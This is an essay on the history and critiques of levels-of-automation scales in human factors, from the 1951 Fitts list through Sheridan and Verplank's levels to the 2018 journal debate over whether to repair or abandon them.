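# Critiques of levels-of-automation scales, from MABA-MABA to the 2018 debate

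## What the level scales say and what they were made for, 1951 to 2000

A level-of-automation scale is an ordered list of ways to share a task between a person and a machine, ranging from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Psychologists and engineers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, drew up such scales to help decide how much of a job a machine should do. Designers of cockpits, control rooms and hospital equipment all have to make that decision. The best-known scale today is probably the one from 0 to 5 for self-driving cars.

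Since 2002, a group of human factors researchers has argued that the scales mislead system designers. Others have defended the scales or tried to repair them. Much of the dispute concerns short, popular versions that differ from the originals, so this section describes what the originals contained and what they were made for.

### The Fitts list

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. Research on it began with *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Ten psychologists wrote it, and more than twenty-five other experts contributed suggestions and criticisms. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, wrote in the foreword that for most of the century psychologists had selected and trained workers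 to suit the equipment, but that the new principle was for engineers to build the equipment to suit the workers.

One page of the report became famous. It contains six statements about what people did better than the machines of the day and five about what the machines did better. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) dates the nickname MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at") to 1970. Read literally, the list amounts to a design rule: automate whatever the machine does better, and leave the rest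 to the operator.

Fitts and the other psychologists were careful to compare people with "present-day machines", and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later. They listed people as better at storing very large amounts of information for long periods, which computers made untrue long ago. They also recognised that cost, technical feasibility, training and the upkeep of skills might affect the decision.

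In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan granted that the facts in the existing versions of the list were "all correct" but rejected the comparison behind them. In his view, people and machines complement each other, and comparing them function by function misses how they work together. Another objection was that the list is static. Either a person or a computer can do many tasks acceptably, so a designer might let the work shift between them as the situation changes instead of assigning it permanently. Yet a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation.

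De Winter and Dodou think the list lasted because it is a good scientific theory, one that is simple, general and roughly right that people automate to improve performance. But they say such a theory is meant to explain or predict how designers allocate tasks, not to guide engineering decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the list, but it does not justify using the list to decide allocations.

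### Ten levels for a robot arm under the sea

Read literally, the Fitts list assigns each function entirely to either the human or the machine. In the 1970s, Sheridan and Verplank, two engineers at MIT, needed something in between. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Human divers were reaching their limits of depth and skill. A fully autonomous robot would have been attractive, but nobody knew how to build one for such work. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a person gives orders to a computer, watches it carry them out and steps in when necessary.

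An experimental system from the same laboratory shows what this meant in practice. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position with a button and entered a short string of commands. The computer then made the arm grip the nut, give it a half turn and pull. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm repeated the cycle. Otherwise, the program ended and control returned to the operator, who could also stop the arm or take it over at any point.

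Sheridan and Verplank used ten levels to describe the possible divisions of labour. The table condenses them, following the wording that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) popularised.

| Level | How human and computer share the decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
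| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the human |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options |
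| 1 | The computer offers no help; the human decides and acts |

Most people who cite the scale know only a list of this kind. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the 1978 table ran to three pages. The table had a column describing each level, one for the human's functions and one for the computer's, with arrows between the last two. The functions were requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it.

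The short 2000 version of level 6 leaves out a requirement that was in the 1978 version. In the 1978 wording, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". To meet that condition, someone has to work out how long a person needs to notice the message, understand it and object. In the 2000 wording, the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto" before it acts, which might be only two seconds.

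The columns show how the human and the computer depend on each other, which neither sentence does. Johnson and colleagues redrew Level 6 as a small diagram, adding the reporting step from Level 8 so that one picture would show every element. The human asks for options and the computer fetches them. The human then asks for a choice, the computer makes one, the human approves it and the computer starts. Each arrow marks one of these dependencies, and half of the entries are things for the human to do. Nearly every line of the condensed list has the computer as its subject, so a reader can easily conclude that the human just does whatever is left. The fuller table is also incomplete. Johnson and colleagues note that Level 6 calls for a way to stop the computer but that the columns include no such function.

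The condensed list also omits the original title. Sheridan and Verplank had headed their table as levels for "a single elemental decisive step", which is far smaller than a job or a vehicle. In the nut-and-bolt example, the computer decides by itself after each turn whether the nut is off, so the system is near the top of the scale for that step. The operator still decides what to take apart and when, which puts the system near the bottom for that decision. No single number describes the whole arrangement, and the original title did not suggest that one should. Researchers later applied the levels to whole systems and teams anyway. Sheridan remarked afterwards that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

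### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues circulated a shorter list of levels and also argued that the question "how much automation?" is incomplete without "of what?" They separated four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Human factors researchers usually call these the stages of automation.

In hospital care, a monitor that sounds an alert when a symptom looks abnormal automates the first stage, because it directs the staff's attention to some information and away from the rest. Software that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis automates the second stage. A program that recommends a treatment automates the third, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug automates the fourth.

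Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital might automate diagnosis fully and leave the choice of treatment to a physician, or have a physician make the diagnosis and a program choose the treatment. People could also handle the alert, the diagnosis and the prescription, and use a pump that runs by itself once somebody has set the dose. A complete description of such a system therefore gives four levels, one for each stage. The old ten-level scale mainly describes the third stage, because its levels concern options and choices.

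The profile makes the scale less simple. Other things being equal, a program that acts on its own is clearly more automated than one that waits for approval. But the four-stage model alone does not determine whether a hospital with automatic diagnosis and manual treatment is more or less automated than one with the reverse. Later researchers tried to restore a single ranking, the degree of automation, by counting both higher levels and later stages as more automated.

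Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made a fairly strong but qualified claim about design. They presented their model as "an objective basis for deciding" which functions to automate and how far, and they included examples of recommended types and levels. They did not prescribe one best level for every system, or even for all the stages of a single system. A designer who follows them uses the model to propose a type and level for each function, then evaluates the proposal using evidence from outside the model. The primary criterion is the effect on the people who will work with the system. Secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

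They also wrote in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can impose new demands for coordination on the operator. They thus rejected the belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Critics, who called this belief the substitution myth, would soon tie levels and lists to it.

### The operator out of the loop

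Effects on people had become the main criterion because designers kept finding that a person who only supervises a machine's work may lose track of what is going on. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of a system's current state and where it is heading, and an operator who has lost it is "out of the loop". Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, the company of the situation awareness researcher Mica Endsley, describe awareness of both the state of the automation and the state of the system it controls. Out-of-the-loop operators have trouble detecting that something has failed and then working out what the system is doing.

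One of the accidents in those slides, the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg, shows how small the slip can be. The crew may have misread which mode the automation was in, and so commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At normal approach speeds, a 3.3-degree slope means descending at well under 1,000 feet per minute. On this account, the autopilot did what its settings required, but the pilots misunderstood those settings.

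The working group of 1951 had already taken the view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines and that designers might do well to give the machines the main responsibility for monitoring. Viteles expected readers to dispute this and thought experiments could settle it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them. The classic approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, when a clear picture of the process matters most.

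If full automation pushes people out of the loop and manual work wastes the computer, an intermediate level might use the computer while keeping operators involved enough to stay aware. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) examined this idea by comparing several levels in a dynamic control task on joint human-computer performance, operator awareness and workload. The veto at level 6 keeps a person in the decision, but it is of little use unless that person already knows enough about the situation to see that the computer has chosen badly. The lumberjack effect, a later hypothesis that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails, gave researchers a way to test the same worry across many studies.

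### Three uses of a scale

By 2000, people were using the levels to describe systems, to predict how operators would perform, and to choose designs. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump proposes a dose and delivers it once a nurse approves. Saying that the pump is at Level 5 is a descriptive use of the scale. Saying that nurses would catch fewer wrong doses at Level 7, where the pump acts first and reports afterwards, is a predictive use. Concluding that the pump should be built at Level 5 is a prescriptive use.

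These uses fail in different ways, so an objection to one need not apply to the others. The label is a poor one if two competent engineers looking at the same pump put it at different levels. The forecast is wrong if nurses at Level 7 catch just as many errors. The prescription can be bad advice even if the label and the forecast are both correct. For example, requests for approval might reach a nurse who is busy at another bed, and the ward might have needed a different way of sharing the work that isn't on the scale.

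The works described above give different weight to description, prediction and prescription. Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly described the options open to a designer of undersea equipment. Endsley and Kaber treated levels as a possible predictor of performance. The Fitts list, read literally, is prescriptive. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted one model to classify automation, predict its consequences for people and guide design decisions, so their model is open to objections about all three uses.

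Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics who joined the debate in 2018, wrote that models of types and levels may not be "descriptive of operator behavior in complex systems" and that the models' predictions don't match what is observed in real life. They also wanted research to turn to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. Their complaint about description concerns the behaviour of operators. Even if it is entirely right, the pump still waits for a nurse's approval and so belongs at Level 5.

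## The case against allocating work by level, 2002 to 2013

The modern case against dividing work by lists and levels begins with *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, a five-page article by Dekker and Woods (2002). They argued that such methods could not improve the coordination of people and automation, however much researchers refined them. David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University's Institute for Ergonomics, contributed to most of the criticism over the next decade.

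### From "who does what" to getting along

The argument starts with the assumption a designer must make to rely on a list, that a task can move from a person to a machine without changing the person's other tasks. Suppose a hospital buys an infusion pump that calculates doses as well as delivering them. Moving "calculate the dose" from the nurse's column to the pump's column describes the whole change only if the nurse's other tasks stay the same. This assumption is called the substitution myth, a name that de Winter and Dodou trace to a 1997 work by Sarter and colleagues.

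Dekker and Woods rejected the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses", which a designer has to accept in order to use a Fitts list literally. Automation, they wrote, "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". With the new pump, the nurse does no arithmetic but has to enter the patient's weight correctly, learn the menus and decide whether to believe a figure that looks odd. None of those tasks was in either column before. The nurse's abilities may change too, since someone who rarely works out a dose by hand will probably get worse at spotting a wrong one.

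If they are right, a longer list or a scale with more levels doesn't help, because it only divides the tasks more finely, and those tasks will have changed by the time the machine arrives. They advised developers to ask "How do we make them get along together?" instead of "who does what".

In *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), Christoffersen and Woods argued that many human-machine systems work adequately only because their operators are resourceful enough to cope with machines that communicate badly. They were responding to investigators' traditional practice of blaming human error when people and machines fail at a joint task.

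Nehemiah Jordan had come close to this position in 1963. He argued that engineers who compare a person with a machine function by function must describe the person in terms that also fit a machine. But if they can describe a human function that exactly, they can usually build a machine that performs it better, so the method tends to "design the man out of the system". Fitts recognised the same paradox in 1962, and de Winter and Dodou report that by then he regarded the effort to make a list as "trivial and somewhat misleading". Dekker and Woods put more weight than Jordan on what happens once the machine arrives and people adapt to it.

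Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that automation changes work, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had said so in 2000. It follows that "who does what" is an incomplete question, but not that designers can do without it. A designer can assign dose calculation to the pump, expect the nurse's job to change, watch nurses use a prototype and then revise the assignment. Even a team whose members get along perfectly still has to settle who gives the drug.

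Woods had once defended something like this view in public. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarised a 1997 debate in which Woods and Peter Hancock opposed the motion that nobody could ever allocate functions rationally. Debaters don't always argue their own opinions, so this is weak evidence of what Woods believed.

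### The replies

Dekker and Woods aimed the "abracadabra" in their title at the framework Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. In a 2008 reply, the three complained that Dekker and Woods had caricatured their framework, and pointed to several factual and conceptual errors in the description of it.

Much of the reply concerns a different criticism. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel had argued that researchers in the field tended to treat everyday notions as scientific ones. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to stop checking automation. They argued that such a notion replaces one label with another, resists falsification and is easily applied to situations it was never meant to cover. Parasuraman and colleagues answered with a large body of experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust, which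 researchers measure through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings.

Designers who follow the 2000 framework judge an allocation mainly by its effects on people, and researchers express many of those effects as workload or situation awareness. If those terms meant nothing, the framework would lose its main test. The experiments give good reason to think the terms are meaningful, but they don't settle whether a designer who starts from levels ends up with a better system than one who starts from teamwork, which is what Dekker and Woods had disputed.

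The dispute continues. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) describes the 2004 critique as "thoroughly debunked" by the 2008 reply, in response to de Winter and Eisma, who had cited the critique with approval a year earlier. Some researchers on function allocation have been more receptive to such critiques. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites Dekker and Woods on the need to move beyond "who does what", although the paper is itself about allocating functions.

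De Winter had earlier been on the other side from Dekker, at least about the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou judged the list by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for theories:

- **Plausibility.** The list leaves out fatigue, job satisfaction, safety and much else, but its main assumption, that people automate to get better performance, is reasonable.
- **Explanatory adequacy.** The eleven statements don't contradict one another, and they rest on what psychologists knew about human limits.
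- **Interpretability.** Anyone can understand the list, which has no equations or interconnected functions.
- **Simplicity.** De Winter and Dodou found only two simpler formulations, and both were the same list in a reduced form.
- **Descriptive adequacy.** In existing systems, machines usually collect data and run the automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide.
- **Generalisability.** The list covers physical and mental functions alike and, more arguably, has stayed valid over time.

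The last claim is the weakest. De Winter and Dodou concede that machines have caught up on some of the eleven statements, and Sheridan calls the list "now well out of date" in *Automation as alien*.

They also answered Dekker and Woods directly, arguing that the list cannot treat machines as simple substitutes for people because distinctively human abilities such as improvising and judging are central to it. This seems to miss the objection, which is that the nurse's remaining work changes even if the pump takes over only what pumps do best. They are more convincing when they say that theories of human-machine partnership give a designer no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function, and that such theories are hard to test. The second complaint is much like the one Dekker and Hollnagel had made about complacency.

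### The Defense Science Board

In 2012 the criticism reached people who buy equipment. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, had set up a task force to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively" in military missions. The task force's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the Department of Defense "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy". This advice did not come from sceptics about machines, since the task force also concluded that the armed services were underusing autonomy.

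The task force had seen the services spend heavily on defining levels and using them as roadmaps, with each level a milestone for developers. It traced the practice to popular versions of Sheridan's early work, which readers wrongly took to mean that a computer takes over a complete task, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that the levels are steps of increasing difficulty. A mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time. A drone might follow its planned route without help while one person steers the camera and another decides where the drone should go next. The drone is then operating at several levels at once, and the mix can change later in the mission.

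According to the task force, roadmaps of this kind drew attention to the computer and away from its operators, which led to brittle designs that needed extra staff and adapted poorly to new missions. It is hard to know how much the levels were to blame, because the same report also attributes extra staffing to the military's rush to put unmanned systems into combat without adequate training or time to work out how to use them.

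The task force mostly rejected using the scale prescriptively and giving a whole vehicle one label. It accepted that Sheridan's levels had been a vocabulary for describing the state of interaction at a given moment. It proposed replacing the scale with a framework for examining a design from three angles: who in the chain of command uses each function, how the division of work shifts during the mission, and what the design gives up. For example, a planning algorithm that is optimal in well-understood situations may make the whole system worse at handling surprises.

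The framework calls for "explicit allocation of cognitive functions and responsibilities between the human and computer". So the task force dropped the levels but still asked how to divide work between human and computer, the question Dekker and Woods had told developers to abandon, even though Woods was a member. It also described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to delegation under light supervision, which is still a single scale, but without discrete levels.

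### Two kinds of autonomy

A year later, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, started from the task force's findings. Woods, one of its four authors, had also worked on the task force's report, so the two are not independent sources. The article goes further than the report and gives the fullest list of objections to levels from this period.

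Bradshaw and colleagues list the idea that autonomy is one-dimensional as Myth 1. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control, because a machine can have much of one and little of the other.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine do more than it can manage | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
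| **Low self-directedness** | The machine is a burden on its operators | Under-reliance: people hold back a capable machine |

Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a mistake could have such serious consequences. That caution may have been justified, since nobody can go to Mars to free a stuck rover. Still, the example shows that a machine's place on a scale of control reveals little about what it can do.

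Even a machine with plenty of both can be a poor partner. Woods calls this problem "strong silent automation," which works well but gives people no sign of what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Operators then can't predict what it will do or step in sensibly. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, but Bradshaw and colleagues attribute it to what the machine fails to communicate rather than to how much of the work it does.

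### Seven reasons against levels

Myth 2 is that levels of autonomy give a useful scientific grounding for development roadmaps. After quoting the Defense Science Board, Bradshaw and colleagues add seven reasons of their own:

1. People who use levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent, such as reasoning and acting, or doing a task and coordinating with a team.
2. The levels are not consistently ordinal: it isn't always clear which of two actions is higher.
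3. Autonomy depends on context, so designers can't automate a function well without understanding the task and its goals.
4. Levels encourage oversimplification, for instance by making simultaneous activities look sequential.
5. Many present and future problems concern teamwork, and levels deal only with the separation of duties.
6. The concept is not centred on people, so designers have to add separately that technology must be usable and understandable.
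7. Levels give designers too little help in turning an analysis of the work into software.

The last three reasons criticize the scale as a guide to design. They would be serious if a designer used only the scale, but the 2000 framework did not recommend that. The framework also partly addresses the first reason by giving analysis, decision and action separate levels, though it does not cover teamwork. The claim about order is the most basic of the seven, because levels without an order do not form a scale.

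Suppose that in one hospital, software makes the diagnosis by itself and physicians choose the treatment unaided. In another, physicians make the diagnosis unaided and a program then offers them a list of possible treatments. The first hospital has a higher level of automation, but at an earlier stage. To say which is more automated, someone would need to know how many levels of automation in diagnosis equal one level in treatment, and nobody does. The researchers who later used the degree of automation to compare experiments conceded that they could not rank such a pair, and the systems they compared did not include one.

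Bradshaw and colleagues are therefore right about whole systems. These can only be partially ordered by how automated they are, meaning that some pairs have a clear ranking and others have none. For example, if two hospitals differ only in that one's program recommends a treatment and the other's orders it without asking, the second hospital is more automated.

A scale that covers only one stage avoids this problem because it doesn't have to weigh one stage against another, but it still has a smaller one. The upper half of the ten-level scale combines whether the human can stop the computer before it acts with what the computer reports afterwards. For example, one pump might give the nurse ten seconds to veto a dose but report it afterwards only if asked, while another delivers the dose at once and always reports it. The first pump gives the nurse more control but less information, so neither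 is clearly higher on the scale. A designer can fix this by rating control and reporting separately, and the problem doesn't arise when two designs differ in only one of them.

Bradshaw and colleagues' further argument about order is that a machine may be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at once. This is an objection to reading the levels as a ranking of ability, but not to a scale that records only who decides and who acts. On such a scale, an unreliable pump that delivers doses without human approval is still at a high level of automation.

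### The other myths, and a forecast

The remaining five myths concern autonomy more generally. Myth 3 is that autonomy is a "widget", a part that engineers can add to a machine. Bradshaw and colleagues instead use the term to describe how the machine, the work and the situation interact. Myth 4 is that autonomous systems really are autonomous. A thermostat works well on its own in a house, but it would be inadequate as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL also seems highly autonomous, but the job depends heavily on the rest of the team.

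Myth 5 is that full autonomy would remove the need for collaboration. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run spacecraft without people because signals from Earth would take too long. Yet human experts played crucial roles in nearly all the hardest deployments up to 2013, including those of military drones, underwater vehicles and disaster robots. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some manufacturing jobs.

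Myth 6, a version of the substitution myth, is that machines simply replace or multiply human ability. But if a robot does a household chore, its owner still has to set the goal, watch the robot's progress and correct it. Myth 7 is that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. In response, the paper cites what Woods and Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems: when new technology makes a task more efficient, organisations use the gain to demand more work at a faster pace, so the people involved are no less busy.

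Most of these arguments concern how people and machines organise joint work, so they would apply even to a very able machine. An operator who can't tell what a machine is doing is in trouble however capable it is. But in discussing Myth 6, Bradshaw and colleagues also predicted that, for the foreseeable future, even the brightest machine agents would be "limited in the generality, if not the depth" of their inference, perception, adaptability and social skills. They expected people to keep supplying the observation, learning and sensitivity to context that let a work system adapt.

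This has failed as a forecast about reasoning. By late 2026, a single general-purpose AI model can write software, prove difficult theorems, argue persuasively and plan experiments, and agents built on such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The sensory part is harder to judge, because these agents work mostly through text, images and other software. Either way, workplace designers can no longer assume that machines will be narrow and that adaptability must come from people. It was an odd assumption for these critics to make, since it is itself a short list of what people and machines are better at.

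More general machines also change where the substitution argument applies. It is strongest when a machine takes over part of a job and a person does the rest. If an agent takes over a whole job, including the planning and the checking, no operator remains whose work could change unexpectedly. The effects then fall on colleagues who used to deal with that operator, and on whoever must answer for the result. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how much authority to delegate. That claim depends on law and custom, so more capable machines do not by themselves overturn it.

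## The 2018 exchange: repair the scales or abandon them

In 2018, critics and defenders of the scales debated them in a single issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had run the 1999 levels-of-automation experiment with Endsley, wrote the lead paper, *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling*, and other researchers wrote commentaries on it. Kaber wanted to keep the scales but thought they needed considerable work.

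### Kaber's repair

Kaber conceded much of the critics' case. *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, EE World Online's summary of the issue for engineers, lists some of the criticisms that Kaber noted: some levels should not be used, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the most hostile of the replies, Jamieson and Skraaning say Kaber also acknowledged that individual experiments on levels had given conflicting results and shared their doubt that the models describe how operators behave.

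Kaber's remedy was to add more detail to the scales. Slides from a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), summarised the 2018 paper as a call for "descriptive accounts" of how people respond to each level. An ordinary scale records that at Level 5 the infusion pump waits for a nurse's approval. Kaber's account would add how well nurses perform at that level, how hard they have to work and how much they know about what is going on, on a normal shift and when something has gone wrong. Although Kaber called these accounts descriptive, a designer would use them to predict performance.

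The worked example was the driving scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. According to *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 3 car handles all aspects of driving while the driver stays available to take over if the system can no longer operate. Kaber argued that Level 3 should involve the driver more, particularly in navigating, monitoring the surroundings, and monitoring the system and stepping in. Someone who has been following the route and watching the traffic probably knows more about the situation when they have to take over than someone who has been reading. Sheridan's *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2018) also analysed ways to improve the definition of Level 3.

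Kaber's version has three drawbacks. It makes Level 3 harder to tell apart from Level 2, because a Level 2 driver already supervises the system all the time, and a Level 3 driver who watches both the road and the system is doing much the same job. It also gives the driver more monitoring to do, which Fitts and the other psychologists of 1951 thought people did extremely poorly. Finally, it turns the example from a prediction into a recommendation about how to build cars, since it makes a claim about what Level 3 should involve.

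The 2019 slides also describe an effect that the driving scale leaves out. Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping handle frequent, minor hazards, so drivers get less practice but remain responsible for the rarer, more serious ones. Kaber pointed out that drivers may lose the skill to handle moderate hazards faster than engineers can automate the task. Whether this happens depends on the rates of skill loss and automation, which a level number doesn't include. A detailed enough description of each level could include both rates, but somebody would have to measure them.

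### The missing data

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anybody would collect the performance data needed to repair the scales. In twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, they had found that human factors models did little to predict performance. Fitts and colleagues had recognised in 1951 that comparing people with machines would take a research programme to collect performance data. In 1985 H. E. Price found that methods of function allocation still presumed large quantities of such data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. These data, Price wrote, "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning thought events had proved Price right, and that finer-grained levels would need even more data.

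*Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), Burns's commentary, is more hopeful and treats massive data collection as an opportunity for a more data-driven approach. Cars and industrial equipment do record far more than they did in 1985, but those records cover people using existing designs, and Price's complaint was about new ones. A hospital supplier choosing between two pumps that nobody has built yet has no logs from either.

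The supplier may not need precise numbers, though. It would help just to know that nurses catch fewer wrong doses at Level 7 than at Level 5, and a reliable ranking takes less data than a reliable error rate. So Price's objection applies more strongly to the detailed tables Kaber wanted than to rough predictions about the direction of an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the rough predictions had also failed, at least for professionals doing complex work. They preferred to build prototypes, test them with operators and draw design principles from the results.

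### Faulty concepts, and nothing to replace them

Jamieson and Skraaning saw no systematic flaw in how researchers had run the experiments that would explain why the predictions had done so badly. They therefore turned to Jordan, who had written in 1963 that when hard work leads a science into a dead end, the cause is probably faulty concepts and not a shortage of facts. By that reasoning, a scale with finer levels won't help if "level" is the wrong way to divide up automation.

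This suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence Jamieson and Skraaning give for it is mixed. They accept that the published experiments support using levels to make valid and useful predictions for simple work environments, which shouldn't be possible if the concept were thoroughly faulty. It seems at least as likely that levels do affect performance, but that many other things affect it more in a control room. Their conclusion is more cautious than their use of Jordan suggests, since they call faulty concepts "as likely" an explanation as insufficient facts.

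Kaber still defended the scales because they were "handy" and because human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned how handy a model with poor predictive value could be, especially for designing safety-critical equipment. They also rejected the idea that researchers must keep a theory until they have a replacement, arguing that this attitude gets in the way of finding one. They agreed with Kaber that modelling with levels was in its infancy, but added that the infancy had lasted 65 years.

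The critics are right about prediction. A designer who trusts a bad forecast may skip the prototype test they would have run if they knew no forecast was available. But engineers still need words for the difference between a pump that waits for approval and one that doesn't, and they can keep using the labels after giving up the forecasts.

### Questions from a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning also objected to what designers fail to ask when they start from levels. The tradition implies that a designer adjusts how much the machine does and then watches the effect on performance, workload and situation awareness. While developing concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, the two had run into other questions:

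- Should operators deal with many automated agents, each running one component or subsystem, or with a single agent that speaks for all of them?
- Should one member of the crew communicate with the automation, or should the whole crew share the job?
- Should these exchanges be private, or should everyone in the room be able to follow them?

They found no useful guidance on any of this in research on levels. A level doesn't specify details such as who sees the automation's reports. For example, the automation in two control rooms might adjust the valves by itself and always report afterwards, which is Level 7. In one room, the reports go to a single operator's screen, and in the other, they appear on a wall display that the whole crew can see. If that operator misreads a report, somebody else may notice in the second room but probably not in the first, so the second room is likely to be safer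 even though the level is the same.

The argument shows that levels are an incomplete guide to design, but a designer may still be right to choose a level as well, because the crew has to know whether the valves will operate without its permission. Jamieson and Skraaning also warned that alternative models built only around teamwork or trust could narrow a designer's options in the same way.

### Airlines and drillers

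Two cases from industry support the critics. For the better one, Jamieson and Skraaning quote at length from a 2013 report on flight path management by a working group for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Several airlines had begun with policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. After training and flying with these policies, several of them concluded that the policies assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

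More than one airline reached this conclusion after using levels, and the reason they gave is easy to check. It is hard to say whether a cockpit with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off is more or less automated than one with the reverse, just as it is hard to rank the two hospitals that automate different stages. However, the airlines were writing rules for pilots, not designing cockpits, and the passage doesn't say whether levels predict how pilots perform. The case is strong evidence against giving a whole cockpit one label, but it has little bearing on the other uses of a scale.

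Jamieson and Skraaning considered a separate scale for each cockpit feature, but noted that the more closely the scales fit one cockpit, the less a designer can learn from them about any other.

The second case is an anecdote from a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented the levels of Sheridan and Verplank and those of Endsley and Kaber. A technical group on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea at its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone present found it useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked whether this was really the group's view. Chapman replied that the concept was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

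The silence of one audience is weak evidence, even after five or six meetings, which is more attention than most engineers give to a human factors theory. The story also comes from a critic who was there, and it doesn't include what the group tried to do with the levels or where they failed. Jamieson and Skraaning describe practitioners as split, and Kaber could point to SAE's adoption of a scale for cars.

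Their conclusion is more limited than their title, which refers to throwing the baby out with the bathwater. If the evidence doesn't support the predictions for safety-critical and production-critical work, they wrote, "we must be willing to at least consider rejecting the theory". But they suspected it was too late to save the concept by refining it.

### The defenders

Wickens, who co-wrote the 2000 framework, made the most direct defence of prediction. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that some of Kaber's concerns could be met by both simplifying and elaborating the model that links the degree of automation to the lumberjack effect. According to Kaber, Wickens wanted the changes partly to account for discontinuities in how people respond. For instance, nurses might perform about equally well at Levels 2, 3 and 4 and then much worse once the pump acts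 without asking. A simpler model could merge those three levels, and a more elaborate one could add whatever explains the sudden drop. However, researchers can keep adjusting a model in this way until it fits any set of results, so the revised version needs testing on new experiments.

Endsley kept levels but gave them a smaller role. *From Here to Autonomy*, the 2017 paper behind Endsley's commentary, presents a model of how people oversee autonomous systems that also covers attention, trust and interface design. Endsley's 2018 talk, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, presented the level as one of several choices, along with which functions to automate and when. This largely answers the complaint about the control room, because a designer who uses the model has to think about displays as well as levels.

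Endsley still makes a prediction about amounts of automation, which she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right that such effects are hard to find among professionals, this prediction is doubtful, as are the simpler ones.

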